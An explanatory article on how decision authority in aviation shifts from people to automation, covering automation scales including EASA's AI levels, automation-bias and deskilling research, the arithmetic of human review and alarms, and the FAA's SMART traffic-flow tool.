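# How decisions in aviation pass from people to machines, from decision support to autonomous operation

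## Who decides in aviation, and how degrees of automation are measured

Automation in aviation is the use of machines, today mostly software, to do work that pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and airport staff once did. Airlines, airports and air traffic services use it to plan traffic, keep aircraft apart, predict faults, build crew rosters, recognise faces at the gate and select bags to search. Much of this software is decision support, which informs or advises a person who then decides. Other systems produce a result that stands unless somebody changes it, and a few act on their own. Some of these systems use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly machine learning, where software acquires its behaviour from data. Many others follow fixed rules that engineers wrote.

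Law and company procedure determine who has the authority to make a decision before a machine is involved. Engineers and regulators have built scales of automation to describe how much of that decision a machine then takes over. The scales are useful, but their numbered levels are less exact than they look.

### The people with formal authority

Formal authority is decision-making power that a rule or procedure gives to a named person or system. At least six people hold some of it over an ordinary airline journey, and the captain holds the most. In the United States, the federal regulation *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes the captain the "final authority" on the operation of the aircraft. The captain can turn back, divert or refuse to take off. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the captain can break any of the general operating rules as far as the emergency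 demands, and must send a written report only if the regulator asks for one.

The controller permits or refuses movements on the runway and through controlled airspace by issuing or withholding clearances, each of which allows an aircraft to follow a given route, height or manoeuvre. Under the eCFR's *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, a captain who has obtained a clearance may not deviate from it without an amended one, except in an emergency.

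The captain shares the decision to depart with the dispatcher, an airline employee who plans the flight from the ground and follows its progress. The eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release* requires both to sign the release, and only if both believe the flight is safe, so either can stop it by not signing. The dispatcher must also cancel or replan a flight that cannot safely proceed as released. In the air, the captain keeps command of the aircraft and crew under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). Not every country gives the dispatcher this large a role.

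The certifying maintenance engineer signs the release to service, which states that staff have done the required work properly, and can ground an aircraft by refusing to sign. The security screener lets a passenger or bag through the checkpoint, or holds them until a search settles any doubt. The border officer admits a traveller, refuses entry or sends the person for further questioning.

These powers overlap, and in one case a machine's output changes which of them prevails. Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which can instruct the pilots to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate. A pilot who follows such an instruction, called a resolution advisory, may leave the controller's clearance without asking first. Airlines had to request that exception, and the Air Transport Association petitioned for it in 1989, according to the US regulator, the Federal Aviation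 Administration (FAA), in the Federal Register (1995). The petition described TCAS as an advisory system, not an emergency one. On that description, the existing exception for emergencies did not clearly protect a pilot who left a clearance to follow a resolution advisory.

Practical authority is the power to settle the outcome in fact, whoever is formally responsible. For a dispatch release, planning software works out the route and the fuel, and two people sign that they believe the flight is safe. If neither has the time or the data to redo the calculation, the software has settled the fuel figure, although the rule gives it no power. A system's output can also have legal effect without settling the outcome. A resolution advisory lifts a clearance, but in most aircraft the climb happens only if a pilot flies it.

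### Three scales of automation

The best-known scale did not come from aviation. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and in particular how a person supervises a machine that does part of the job alone. They arranged the ways of dividing a decision between person and computer into ten levels. Most later authors use the wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave the list, which in substance runs:

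1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program so determines.
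10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most in practice. Engineers call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception. A person can refuse the action at either level, but if they are too distracted or overloaded to respond, the machine acts only at level 6. From level 7 upward, the levels differ mainly in what the person learns afterwards. This has little effect on the aircraft in the next thirty seconds, but it matters a great deal to whoever must take over from the machine later.

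A single scale of automation poorly describes a system in which a machine does nearly all of the monitoring but makes none of the decisions. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split the work into four stages, modelled on how people process information: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. They offered the model as a basis for deciding what to automate, because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A designer using it first considers how a given arrangement affects people's mental workload, grasp of the situation, vigilance and skills, and then considers the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action.

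The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) based its own scale on those four stages. The second issue of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning, from March 2024, contains six levels, which EASA uses to decide how much evidence an applicant must supply. For a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) also listed a Level 0 below these.

| EASA AI level | What the system does | Authority of the end user |
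|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct contact with an end user and no link to a decision | None specified |
| 1A: human augmentation | Supports a person in gathering or analysing information | Full |
| 1B: human assistance | Supports a person in choosing what to do | Full |
| 2A: human-AI cooperation | Acts automatically, with the person directing the decisions | Full |
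| 2B: human-AI collaboration | Decides and acts automatically, with the person supervising | Partial |
| 3A: safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically, with a person who can step in for safety or security | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B: non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts with no end user involved | Not applicable |

The right-hand column relies on EASA's definition of authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the approval of the other member, whether person or system. At 2A, the person can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. At 2B, the person can still intervene in every action, but the system makes some decisions with relative independence, and the two must share an understanding of the situation and be able to reassign tasks between them as they go. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot that talks with a single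 human pilot. At 3A, the person no longer follows each action and overrides the system only when necessary for safety or security, as when an operator monitoring a fleet of drones ends one drone's flight after an alert.

EASA's rules classify a system by the highest level that any of its functions reaches, even when it is running in a simpler mode. An applicant in doubt should assume the higher level. EASA considers current accountability practice unaffected up to Level 2, but expects that it will need to be reconsidered at Level 3 because authority passes to the system.

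Whether there should be a level beyond 3B is unsettled. *EASA Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, a 2024 slide presentation by Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, includes one more box, "Level 3C or 4 Autonomous AI", with a question mark over it. Soudain made future work on this level conditional on such systems being acceptable under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI. The slides do not define how this level would differ from 3B, which already runs without an end user.

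In June 2026 EASA (2026) released for comment a draft third issue of the *Concept Paper* that covers Level 3 operations, in which the human is remote or not present at all. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the draft's opening chapters, EASA proposes to meet Article 14 partly through "delegated oversight", in which an independent system emulates a watchful human. Replacing the human overseer with a machine may not be what the Act's drafters intended.

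### One system on all three scales

Controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, called separation. En route, for example, aircraft must be at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A program can track the aircraft on a controller's screen and predict where each will be in a few minutes. When it predicts that two aircraft will lose separation, which is called a conflict, it highlights them.

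This alert sits at level 1, "no help", on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder because the program offers no options, even if the alert is the most valuable thing on the screen. The four stages describe it better because they show that the machine does most of the acquiring and analysing, while the controller does all the choosing and acting. Under EASA's classification it would be 1A, with full authority for the controller.

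Now the program also proposes a turn for one of the aircraft. That is level 4 on the ladder, or level 3 if it shows a short list. Automation has reached the choosing stage, although the controller still gives the instruction. EASA's label becomes 1B. Under EASA's guidance, it would stay 1B if the program showed only some of the possible solutions. But a program that removes options before the controller sees them already has some practical authority, which the label does not reflect.

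In the last version, the program writes the instruction and sends it to the cockpit by data link, a text channel, unless the controller objects before a countdown ends. This version is clearly at level 6 of the ladder, and the program now does some of the work at every stage of the four-stage model.

On EASA's scale, this arrangement looks closest to level 2B, though the classification is debatable. A message goes out without approval if the controller doesn't respond, and EASA uses "authority" to mean deciding without approval, so the controller seems to have only partial authority, as in 2B. However, the controller can check each message and block any of them, which resembles 2A and full authority, and a countdown timer has none of the shared awareness or reassignment of tasks that EASA expects of a 2B system. The rule for doubtful cases points to 2B. If the controller stopped following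 individual messages and looked up only when an alarm sounded, the arrangement would be closer to 3A.

The same calculation can produce either a proposal to the controller or an automatic message. The automatic message is sent even if the controller does nothing, whereas the proposal takes effect only if the controller accepts it.

### Automation without AI

None of the three versions needs AI. A program can project two tracks forward, compare the predicted gap with a fixed distance and pick a turn from a table that an engineer filled in. EASA's 2024 levels apply only to systems that contain a machine-learned model, so this fixed-rule program would have no AI level, even in the version that sends instructions by itself. A neural network that only improved the estimate of an aircraft's climb rate would have an AI level.

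"AI" describes how software acquired its behaviour, while a level of automation describes what the software may do with the result. The two vary independently. TCAS uses conventional logic, yet its advisory can release a pilot from a controller's clearance, which is more formal authority than most neural networks in aviation have. According to the *Automation roadmap* of SESAR JU, the EU partnership for modernising air traffic management, simple tasks can reach high levels of automation without AI, although the partnership expects to need AI for complex ones. Learned software has its own problems, chiefly that engineers cannot trace its behaviour back to written requirements in the usual way. These problems affect how far to trust a system, whatever its authority.

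SESAR JU also has its own numbering, so "Level 2" is unclear unless the scale is named. At SESAR's level 2, the human is a "director" who reviews and can improve the automation's solution. The human "has the final say", but the automation does all the calculations behind the decision. This comes close to giving the human formal authority and the automation much of the practical authority. At level 3, the controller chooses which aircraft the automation will guide. At level 4, the system runs by itself and suggests a return to a lower level when it detects that it may leave the conditions its designers planned for. Unlike a system's EASA label, which is permanent, its SESAR level can therefore change during a shift.

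### What the scales leave out

Most obviously, these scales don't specify how long a person has to intervene. A five-second veto window and a five-minute one are both level 6, and EASA's "ability to intervene" doesn't specify a time either. In five minutes a controller can look at the traffic, think of another solution and telephone a colleague, but five seconds is only enough to read the message and perhaps form a first reaction.

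Workload makes this worse. If the data-link program issues one message in ten minutes, the controller can examine it properly. If it issues twelve in a minute, the controller has at most five seconds for each, and only by doing nothing else. The label and the controller's formal authority are the same in both cases, but at the higher rate practical authority has largely passed to the program. This happens even without automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA acknowledges that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

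Researchers who study automation have more basic complaints. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports on a journal issue in which David Kaber of North Carolina State University reviewed the criticisms, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for an outcome or address the right design question. Replying to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models based on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and wrote of a "frustrating discrepancy" between the models' predictions and real-life observation.

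This is a strong reason not to read a level as a forecast of how controllers or pilots will behave. It is a weaker objection to EASA, which claims only that its levels give the different branches of aviation a consistent reference. "Full authority" in the table describes a system's design and is not a finding about what happens in a control room.

All three scales also describe one person working with one machine, which is rare in aviation. The controller sees the automatic message as a proposal that will be sent unless stopped before a countdown ends, but the captain receives it as an air traffic instruction, as binding under the rules as any other. Its text may not show whether a controller read it. The captain can query it or report being unable to comply, but has less information about the surrounding traffic than the controller who let it pass.

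Once the aircraft turns, its new track and arrival time become inputs for the conflict tool in the next sector, the forecast of demand at the destination, and the airline's estimate of whether the crew will make their next flight. Each of those programs, rated alone, might deserve no more than a 1A. EASA's Level 0 has the same weakness, because a program meets its condition of having no link to decision-making only until somebody connects the output to a tool that does have one.

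## How a recommendation comes to settle the outcome

Advisory software determines outcomes in practice when the people who are free to reject its recommendations accept nearly all of them without checking. They may do this out of carelessness, or because their organisation has arranged the work so that they have no other feasible choice. Accepting the recommendations is sometimes also the better policy.

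### Five routes to practical authority

An output is more likely to stand if it takes effect unless somebody objects. In flow management, which matches traffic to airspace and airport capacity hours ahead, software can set a departure time this way. To change it, a person has to notice a problem, decide it is worth raising and then act.

A list of suggestions can work as a weaker default. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, gave 32 professional pilots three emergencies in an A320 simulator and recorded how they chose an airport to divert to. In one, a power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before landing. Of the 16 pilots whose tablet recommended airports, 11 considered the first few on the list, compared with two of the 16 whose tablet only sorted airports by flying time. All 16 pilots who received recommendations also worked out options of their own, but the recommendations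 influenced which airports they considered.

Lack of time has a stronger effect. Checking an output properly means redoing part of the calculation, and organisations often buy the software because people cannot do that calculation fast enough. A resolution advisory is the extreme case, because pilots have only seconds to respond. High workload can leave people equally short of time in slower jobs. In the SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), British and Spanish regulators reviewed a proposed assistant for en-route controllers and warned that repeated use under high workload may lead to automation bias.

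Some systems also control what the person sees. If a bag scanner sends an officer only the images it flags, the officer can overrule its false alarms but cannot catch its misses, because the other images never reach the officer.

Paperwork can also encourage people to accept a recommendation. Suppose a procedure requires a written reason for rejecting an output but not for accepting one. If an override goes wrong, the person's name and reasoning are on file, whereas someone who accepted an output that goes wrong has followed the procedure. Legal responsibility doesn't necessarily follow the same pattern. The SafeTeam regulators note that liability currently falls on the controller who makes the decision, and that nobody has defined how the tool's developer would share it.

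An earlier system may also have removed alternatives that the person making the final decision cannot restore, however careful they are. A captain has full authority to choose a diversion airport, but only from those the aircraft can reach with the fuel on board, and planning software may have set the fuel load before departure. A screener who searches passengers selected by another program is similarly limited.

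### What a human check adds

Whether unexamined acceptance does harm depends on what an examination would achieve. Suppose a machine is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer catches and corrects a share *c* of those errors, but also wrongly overrides a share *f* of the correct outputs. The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

If a machine is wrong 2% of the time, and a reviewer catches 30% of its errors but spoils 1% of its correct outputs, review increases the number of errors. In 10,000 cases, the machine makes 200 errors. The reviewer corrects 60 of them but adds 98 new ones, which brings the total to 238, or 2.38%.

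Review reduces the number of errors only if *c*, the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer catches, is greater than *f*(1 − *e*)/*e*, where *e* is the machine's error rate and *f* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. If *e* is 2% and *f* is 1%, the reviewer must catch more than 49% of the errors. This requirement gets harder to meet as machines improve. If the machine's error rate falls to 0.2% and the reviewer still spoils 1% of correct outputs, review adds more errors than it removes, even if the reviewer catches every machine error.

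People who review a machine's recommendations can make worse decisions than the machine would alone. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, describe an earlier experiment in which student navigators used an aid that advised them which way to turn to avoid another ship. The aid was right 87% of the time, and the students followed it 71% of the time. Even if the 29 recommendations they rejected in every 100 included all 13 wrong ones, they also rejected 16 correct ones. The students therefore chose the worse turn at least 16% of the time, compared with 13% for the aid alone.

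But counting errors equally can mislead, because a missed conflict can kill people, while a needless turn wastes some fuel. If a missed error does ten times the harm of a wrong override, the reviewer in the first example needs to catch only 4.9% of errors to be worth having. Reviewers are also more useful when they have information that the machine lacks. When Zhang and colleagues showed the Hamburg case to four pilots while planning their study, the pilots pointed out unprompted that many other flights would also divert to Hanover. The scoring formula behind the recommendations had ranked Hanover first without accounting for traffic.

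The formula also helps defend requiring a written justification for overrides. If this requirement cuts wrong overrides from 1% to 0.2%, but discourages enough good ones to lower the catch rate from 30% to 20%, the final error rate is about 1.8%, slightly lower than the machine's alone. The requirement would be much harder to defend if it reduced both kinds of override equally.

All of this assumes that someone knows the machine's error rate. The SafeTeam regulators found that the proposed controller assistant had no way to monitor model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions move away from those in the training data, so its forecasts could get worse without anyone noticing.

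### When real cases are rare

For alarms, the calculation needs three numbers: the share of cases that are real (*p*), the detection rate, which is the share of real cases that the system flags (*d*), and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that it flags (*a*). The share of alarms that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

Suppose one case in 10,000 is real, the detection rate is 95% and the false alarm rate is 2%. A million cases then contain 100 real ones, of which the system flags 95. It also flags 19,998 of the 999,900 harmless cases. Only about one alarm in 210 is real, although both rates look good. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.2% would still leave about 21 false alarms for each real one.

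Somebody who dismissed every one of these alarms would be right more than 99.5% of the time. Staff therefore learn to expect false alarms and spend less time checking each new alarm. False alarms also reduce trust. Pharmer and colleagues note that obvious mistakes such as false alerts may lead people to disregard an aid even when it performs better than they do.

The absence of an alarm has the opposite effect. In the same million cases, five of the nearly 980,000 that the system doesn't flag are real, or about one in 196,000. A person could check unflagged cases for years and find nothing, so they stop checking, usually without missing anything. This is why Alberdi et al. object to terms like "over-reliance", which can suggest the wrong cause and therefore the wrong correction. They argue that the usual responses, training and changes in procedure, don't address all the causes of the behaviour.

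### Experiments on following and taking over

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known experiments on automation bias in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students did a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map. For half of them, an automated aid announced these events and recommended the response. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong but told them the instruments were always accurate.

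Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six more. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted them. Almost a quarter followed all six. The aided students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was actually 94%, so a high opinion of the aid does not explain why they followed its wrong instructions.

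Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap between the groups as a reason for alarm about cockpit design. Yet the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. With the aid, they got about 11 more right on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer right on the 12 where it failed. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on which events are among the 12.

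Professional experience gives only partial protection against automation bias. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that experts as well as novices show it, and that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical work, describes a more recent experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A system in service should be wrong far less often, so its users would get less practice at catching its errors.

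A further problem arises when automation fails and a person has to take over. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared higher with lower degrees of automation. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues write that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but that when the automation failed, people performed worse and understood the situation less well. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

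In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested how well 204 students took over when automation failed in simulated air traffic control. Half the students used software that highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and judged for themselves which pairs would conflict. The other half used software that resolved conflicts by itself. Both versions failed on six of 30 conflicts. Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer than the others to resolve the conflicts it missed, though they resolved about as many. In that time, two airliners flying towards each other at 480 knots each close more than 3 nautical miles, and the required separation is 5 nautical miles.

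The students were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point their workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale. They resolved more of these conflicts when their trust in the automation was above their own average. An earlier experiment by the same group found that rising trust slowed people down, so together the results do not support telling operators to trust their tools less.

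Researchers still dispute how far the lumberjack effect applies to professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning, who are critics of automation levels, tested it with trained operators in a nuclear plant simulation and did not find it. Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the plant failed in that study, while the support software kept working. Software that helps people manage faults could well make them better at managing a faulty valve. This answers the criticism well but adds no evidence about professionals, and Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings.

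Newer experiments do use professionals. In autumn 2025 the German Aerospace Centre had 21 commercial pilots go through three phases of flight with and without an AI assistant, and recorded their gaze, workload and decisions. The researchers were still evaluating the data when CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* described the study.

### Loss of skill

The students who took over late had practised the task by hand the same day, so forgotten skills did not cause their delay. People lose skill over a much longer period, as they stop doing the work themselves, and this reduces the share of errors they can catch as reviewers.

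Inside Science reports on a study in which Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly routine and non-routine flights in a Boeing 747 simulator. Casner separates the hand-eye skills of working the controls, which pilots tend to keep once they have learned them well, from cognitive skills such as troubleshooting and keeping track of the aircraft's position. The cognitive skills are more at risk, and a person needs them to judge a machine's recommendation.

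EASA (2025) surveyed European aviation professionals and found that respondents worried human knowledge and abilities would degrade if AI took over tasks even partly. The survey measured this concern, not whether skills had actually declined. Respondents' average acceptance of eight hypothetical AI applications was 4.4 out of 7.

### Testing the remedies

Explanations are the most popular remedy, and the results are mixed. Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students beforehand what their ship-steering aid took into account: the distance between the ships, efficiency and the navigation rules. These students followed the aid more, and steered more safely, than those in the earlier experiment. But the designers had also added the navigation rules to the aid's calculation, so the improvement may have come partly from more acceptable advice. In a second experiment, showing a confidence rating beside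 each recommendation brought no benefit. Pharmer and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that more transparent automation made people faster and more accurate, but also more dependent on the automation.

Controllers have responded less favourably. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested conflict advice on 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. The display showed a suggested heading alone, the heading with a diagram of headings to avoid, or the heading with both the diagram and a text explanation that included the intended distance between the aircraft. More explanation did not improve the controllers' responses overall, and the trend was slightly downward. Westin and colleagues suggest that once controllers could see the intended distance, they compared it with the margin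 they preferred. If so, the explanation helped them evaluate the advice and gave them grounds to disagree with it.

Controllers may not look at an explanation when they most need one. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), a preliminary study, found that controllers were less likely to seek explanations when the software's advice matched their own approach to the conflict. If the controller and the software have made the same mistake, the controller probably won't read an optional explanation.

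Another remedy is to match the advice to each person's own strategy. Westin and colleagues recount an experiment in which Hilburn and colleagues showed 16 controllers replays of their own past solutions, disguised as advice from automation. The controllers accepted these more often and more quickly than other advice, but still rejected a quarter of them, according to *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors*.

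Westin and colleagues then built a personal model of each controller from a few recorded solutions. In the Swedish simulation, controllers agreed with personal advice more than group advice in one scenario, and more than mathematically optimised advice in the other. In one Italian scenario, they preferred the optimised advice to both. The results were mixed partly because most controllers did not solve the same conflict the same way each time, so the personal models had little consistent behaviour to match. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* describes another trial in which eight experienced controllers worked with advice trained on real controllers' decisions.

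A more serious objection is that acceptance is the wrong measure of success. Westin and colleagues recorded acceptance, agreement, workload and response time, among other things, but not whether controllers caught bad advice. Software that copies a controller's habits will tend to copy their mistakes, which are the errors they are least likely to notice.

A forced delay makes people wait before accepting a recommendation, in the hope that they will think about it. The case for it is strongest where people trust a system too readily. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that users accept more wrong recommendations when their trust is high and reject more correct ones when it is low. If that is right, a uniform delay would slow down the sceptics for little benefit. None of the experiments with pilots or controllers described above tested a delay, and much of their work moves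 too fast to allow one. At twelve messages a minute, a ten-second pause on each would add up to two minutes of waiting for every minute of messages. Plans made hours ahead leave more time for a delay.

A simpler method is to have people decide before they look at the advice. Some of Zhang's pilots did this without being asked, then used the recommendation as a check. But this order doesn't guarantee a real check, because other pilots changed the software's criteria until their favourite airport appeared among the recommendations, and took that as confirmation.

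Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but did not reduce missed events. This is likely because a trained person can question an instruction but has no cue to start looking when an alert is missing.

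Making people answer for their performance has also had limited success. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpit displays and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with, and requiring an extra signature is unlikely to make others behave the same way.

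The main proposal for countering loss of skill is regular practice without the tool. Ophthalmology Times' *Using medical AI as ‘autopilot’ risks deskilling of clinicians* (2026) reports that doctors in London and flight safety experts at Lufthansa have proposed a minimum amount of unaided work for clinicians, modelled on the manual-flying checks that pilots must pass. Casner's findings suggest that such practice should exercise judgement as well as handling. For a controller, that would mean finding and resolving conflicts with the software switched off, in a simulator or when traffic is light enough to manage without it.

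## Planning traffic flows hours ahead

Flow managers match traffic to capacity hours or days ahead, so they have much more time to examine a machine's advice than controllers or pilots. But they work from forecasts, so they often can't tell whether a plan is good when they approve it.

### From forecast to delay

Air traffic services divide airspace into sectors, each handled by one controller or a small team. Software forecasts demand from airline schedules, flight plans and the positions of aircraft already in the air. It projects every flight along its route and counts how many will enter each sector, or land at each airport, in each hour.

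Flow managers then estimate capacity. An airport's capacity depends mostly on which runways are open and how much spacing the wind and visibility require. A sector's capacity depends on how much traffic its controllers can handle, which falls when storms force aircraft off their usual routes and rises if enough controllers are on duty to split the sector in two.

An overload is any hour in which forecast demand exceeds capacity. Flow managers can remove it by holding flights at their departure airports, routing some flights around the sector, or having airlines reschedule or cancel flights. They generally prefer ground delays to airborne ones because a parked aircraft burns little fuel and doesn't need to be kept separated from other traffic.

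Suppose a sector can normally take 50 flights an hour, and a forecast storm will cut that to 40. Airlines plan to send 48 flights through it in the first hour, 36 in the second and 30 in the third. Only the first hour is over capacity, by eight flights. If the flow managers only delay flights, eight spill into the second hour, which has room for four more, so four spill into the third. With flights spread evenly through each hour, the queue takes 2 hours and 24 minutes to clear. It delays 96 flights by a total of 648 minutes, or almost seven minutes each on average.

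If the managers send four of the first hour's flights around the sector, each of those flights takes eight minutes longer. The queue then clears by the end of the second hour, and the total delay falls to 240 minutes. The four detours add 32 minutes of flying but save 408 minutes of waiting. However, if the neighbouring sector is already full, the four flights start a queue there.

The plan depends on the forecast. If the storm misses the sector, the sector's capacity stays at 50 and nobody needed to wait. Flow managers could hold off until the forecast improves, but by then the long flights will have taken off. Only flights from nearby airports can still wait on the ground, so they take most of the delay.

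### How the United States bought SMART

The FAA regulates aviation and runs air traffic control in the United States. Its command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, coordinates traffic flows nationwide. According to the FAA's press release *MODERN SKIES* (2026), different systems hold the data on weather and airport capacity, so controllers often have to use numerous screens and spreadsheets. In the same release, the FAA admitted that it reacts to bottlenecks instead of predicting them.

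In April 2026 The Air Current reported that FAA head Bryan Bedford was personally leading an AI project to change this. Three companies were competing for the work: the data analysis company Palantir, the French aerospace and defence group Thales, and Air Space Intelligence, a start-up that already sold route-planning software to airlines. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that month that controllers would be warned of a conflict an hour and a half or two hours ahead, compared with 15 minutes with current software. Frank Matus of Thales described a much longer range, from six months to a few hours before a flight (Daleo, *FAA Developing ATC Tech to Predict the Future*). Congress had not yet provided money specifically for the project.

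On 22 June the FAA chose Air Space Intelligence for a 12-year, $875 million contract covering two products. Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS) is a data platform for the command centre that uses flight plans, schedules and live aircraft positions to estimate traffic and capacity across the country. Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) builds on FMDS, using its data to recommend changes to schedules and routes, mainly before aircraft depart.

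By this stage the FAA was describing SMART more narrowly than Duffy had in April. Its fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems and leaves controllers responsible for separation. Daleo reports in *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* that officials planned to begin with en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above.

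The FAA began limited operations of SMART on 21 September, with flights at the three main airports around Washington. In October it added the Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami regions. On 10 November it announced that it was extending SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centres, the facilities that control traffic between airports.

### The path of one recommendation

SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. Suppose it predicts that a storm will block the usual route of an afternoon flight from Atlanta to Washington, but that a gap will open further east. Specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send a recommendation to the command centre in Warrenton. The command centre passes it to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on it (Pope,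 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*). If they accept it, the new route goes to the airline, which can also decline it (Hurt, 2026, *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool*).

If anyone along this path does nothing, the flight keeps its original route. This gives SMART less practical authority than a tool whose output takes effect unless somebody objects. SMART would probably be a 1B on EASA's scale, because it helps people choose and they keep full authority.

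Having several reviewers doesn't guarantee a careful review, since each may assume the others have checked. Skitka's two-person crews did no better than people working alone. The local managers probably add the most, because they may know things the data streams don't show, such as that a trainee is working the sector that afternoon.

Accounts differ on who decides locally whether to accept a reroute. Pope says managers do, while Hurt writes that controllers can choose to accept. If a manager accepts, the facility's controllers have to handle the extra traffic, whether or not they would have agreed to it. Once the aircraft is in their sector, they can still turn it to keep it apart from others.

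### The FAA's early results

In its November announcement, the FAA reported that SMART had contributed to 180 reroutes since September. On average, these flights were 10 minutes shorter and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. The savings came to 30 hours of flying and about 14,400 gallons over 50 days, from three or four flights a day. These totals are small for an $875 million contract, though SMART was running in only a few regions and the contract also pays for FMDS.

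The FAA did not say how many recommendations people had rejected. The best available figure comes from Delta Air Lines, which told Hurt that FAA facilities in the Atlanta area had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, or 86%. Delta also said that 29 of its flights accepted SMART reroutes around weather in Atlanta on 4 November. Delta is a customer of Air Space Intelligence, so it is not a disinterested source.

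Local managers could have accepted 86% of the recommendations because they reviewed them carefully and found most of them good, or because they hardly reviewed them at all. The eight refusals would be more informative if the FAA published the reasons for them. If managers refused because a sector was short of staff, the recommendations failed to account for something important. The outcomes of the 50 accepted recommendations would show how often managers approved a bad one.

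There is also no comparison group. Controllers often give pilots shortcuts when traffic allows, so some of the 180 flights would have saved time without SMART. If a flight would have received a six-minute shortcut anyway, the software accounts for only four minutes of a ten-minute saving. The FAA could measure the software's effect by withholding a random half of the recommendations that its specialists approve, then comparing the two groups of flights. Withholding them would be easy to defend, because those flights would follow the plans they already had.

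The FAA also did not report the effects on other flights, which could outweigh the savings on the rerouted ones. In the storm example, the four rerouted flights each flew eight minutes longer to avoid a wait of about six, while the other flights waited a total of about 384 minutes less. An average of the rerouted flights alone would show a loss, even though total delay fell. It would also leave out the harm if a reroute saved one flight ten minutes but pushed a busy sector over its capacity and delayed twenty others.

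Individual examples are hard to check. The FAA told The Dallas Morning News about a cargo flight to Dallas-Fort Worth that took a shorter route on SMART's recommendation, but did not identify the flight, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026). A flight number would have let anyone compare its track with those of similar flights.

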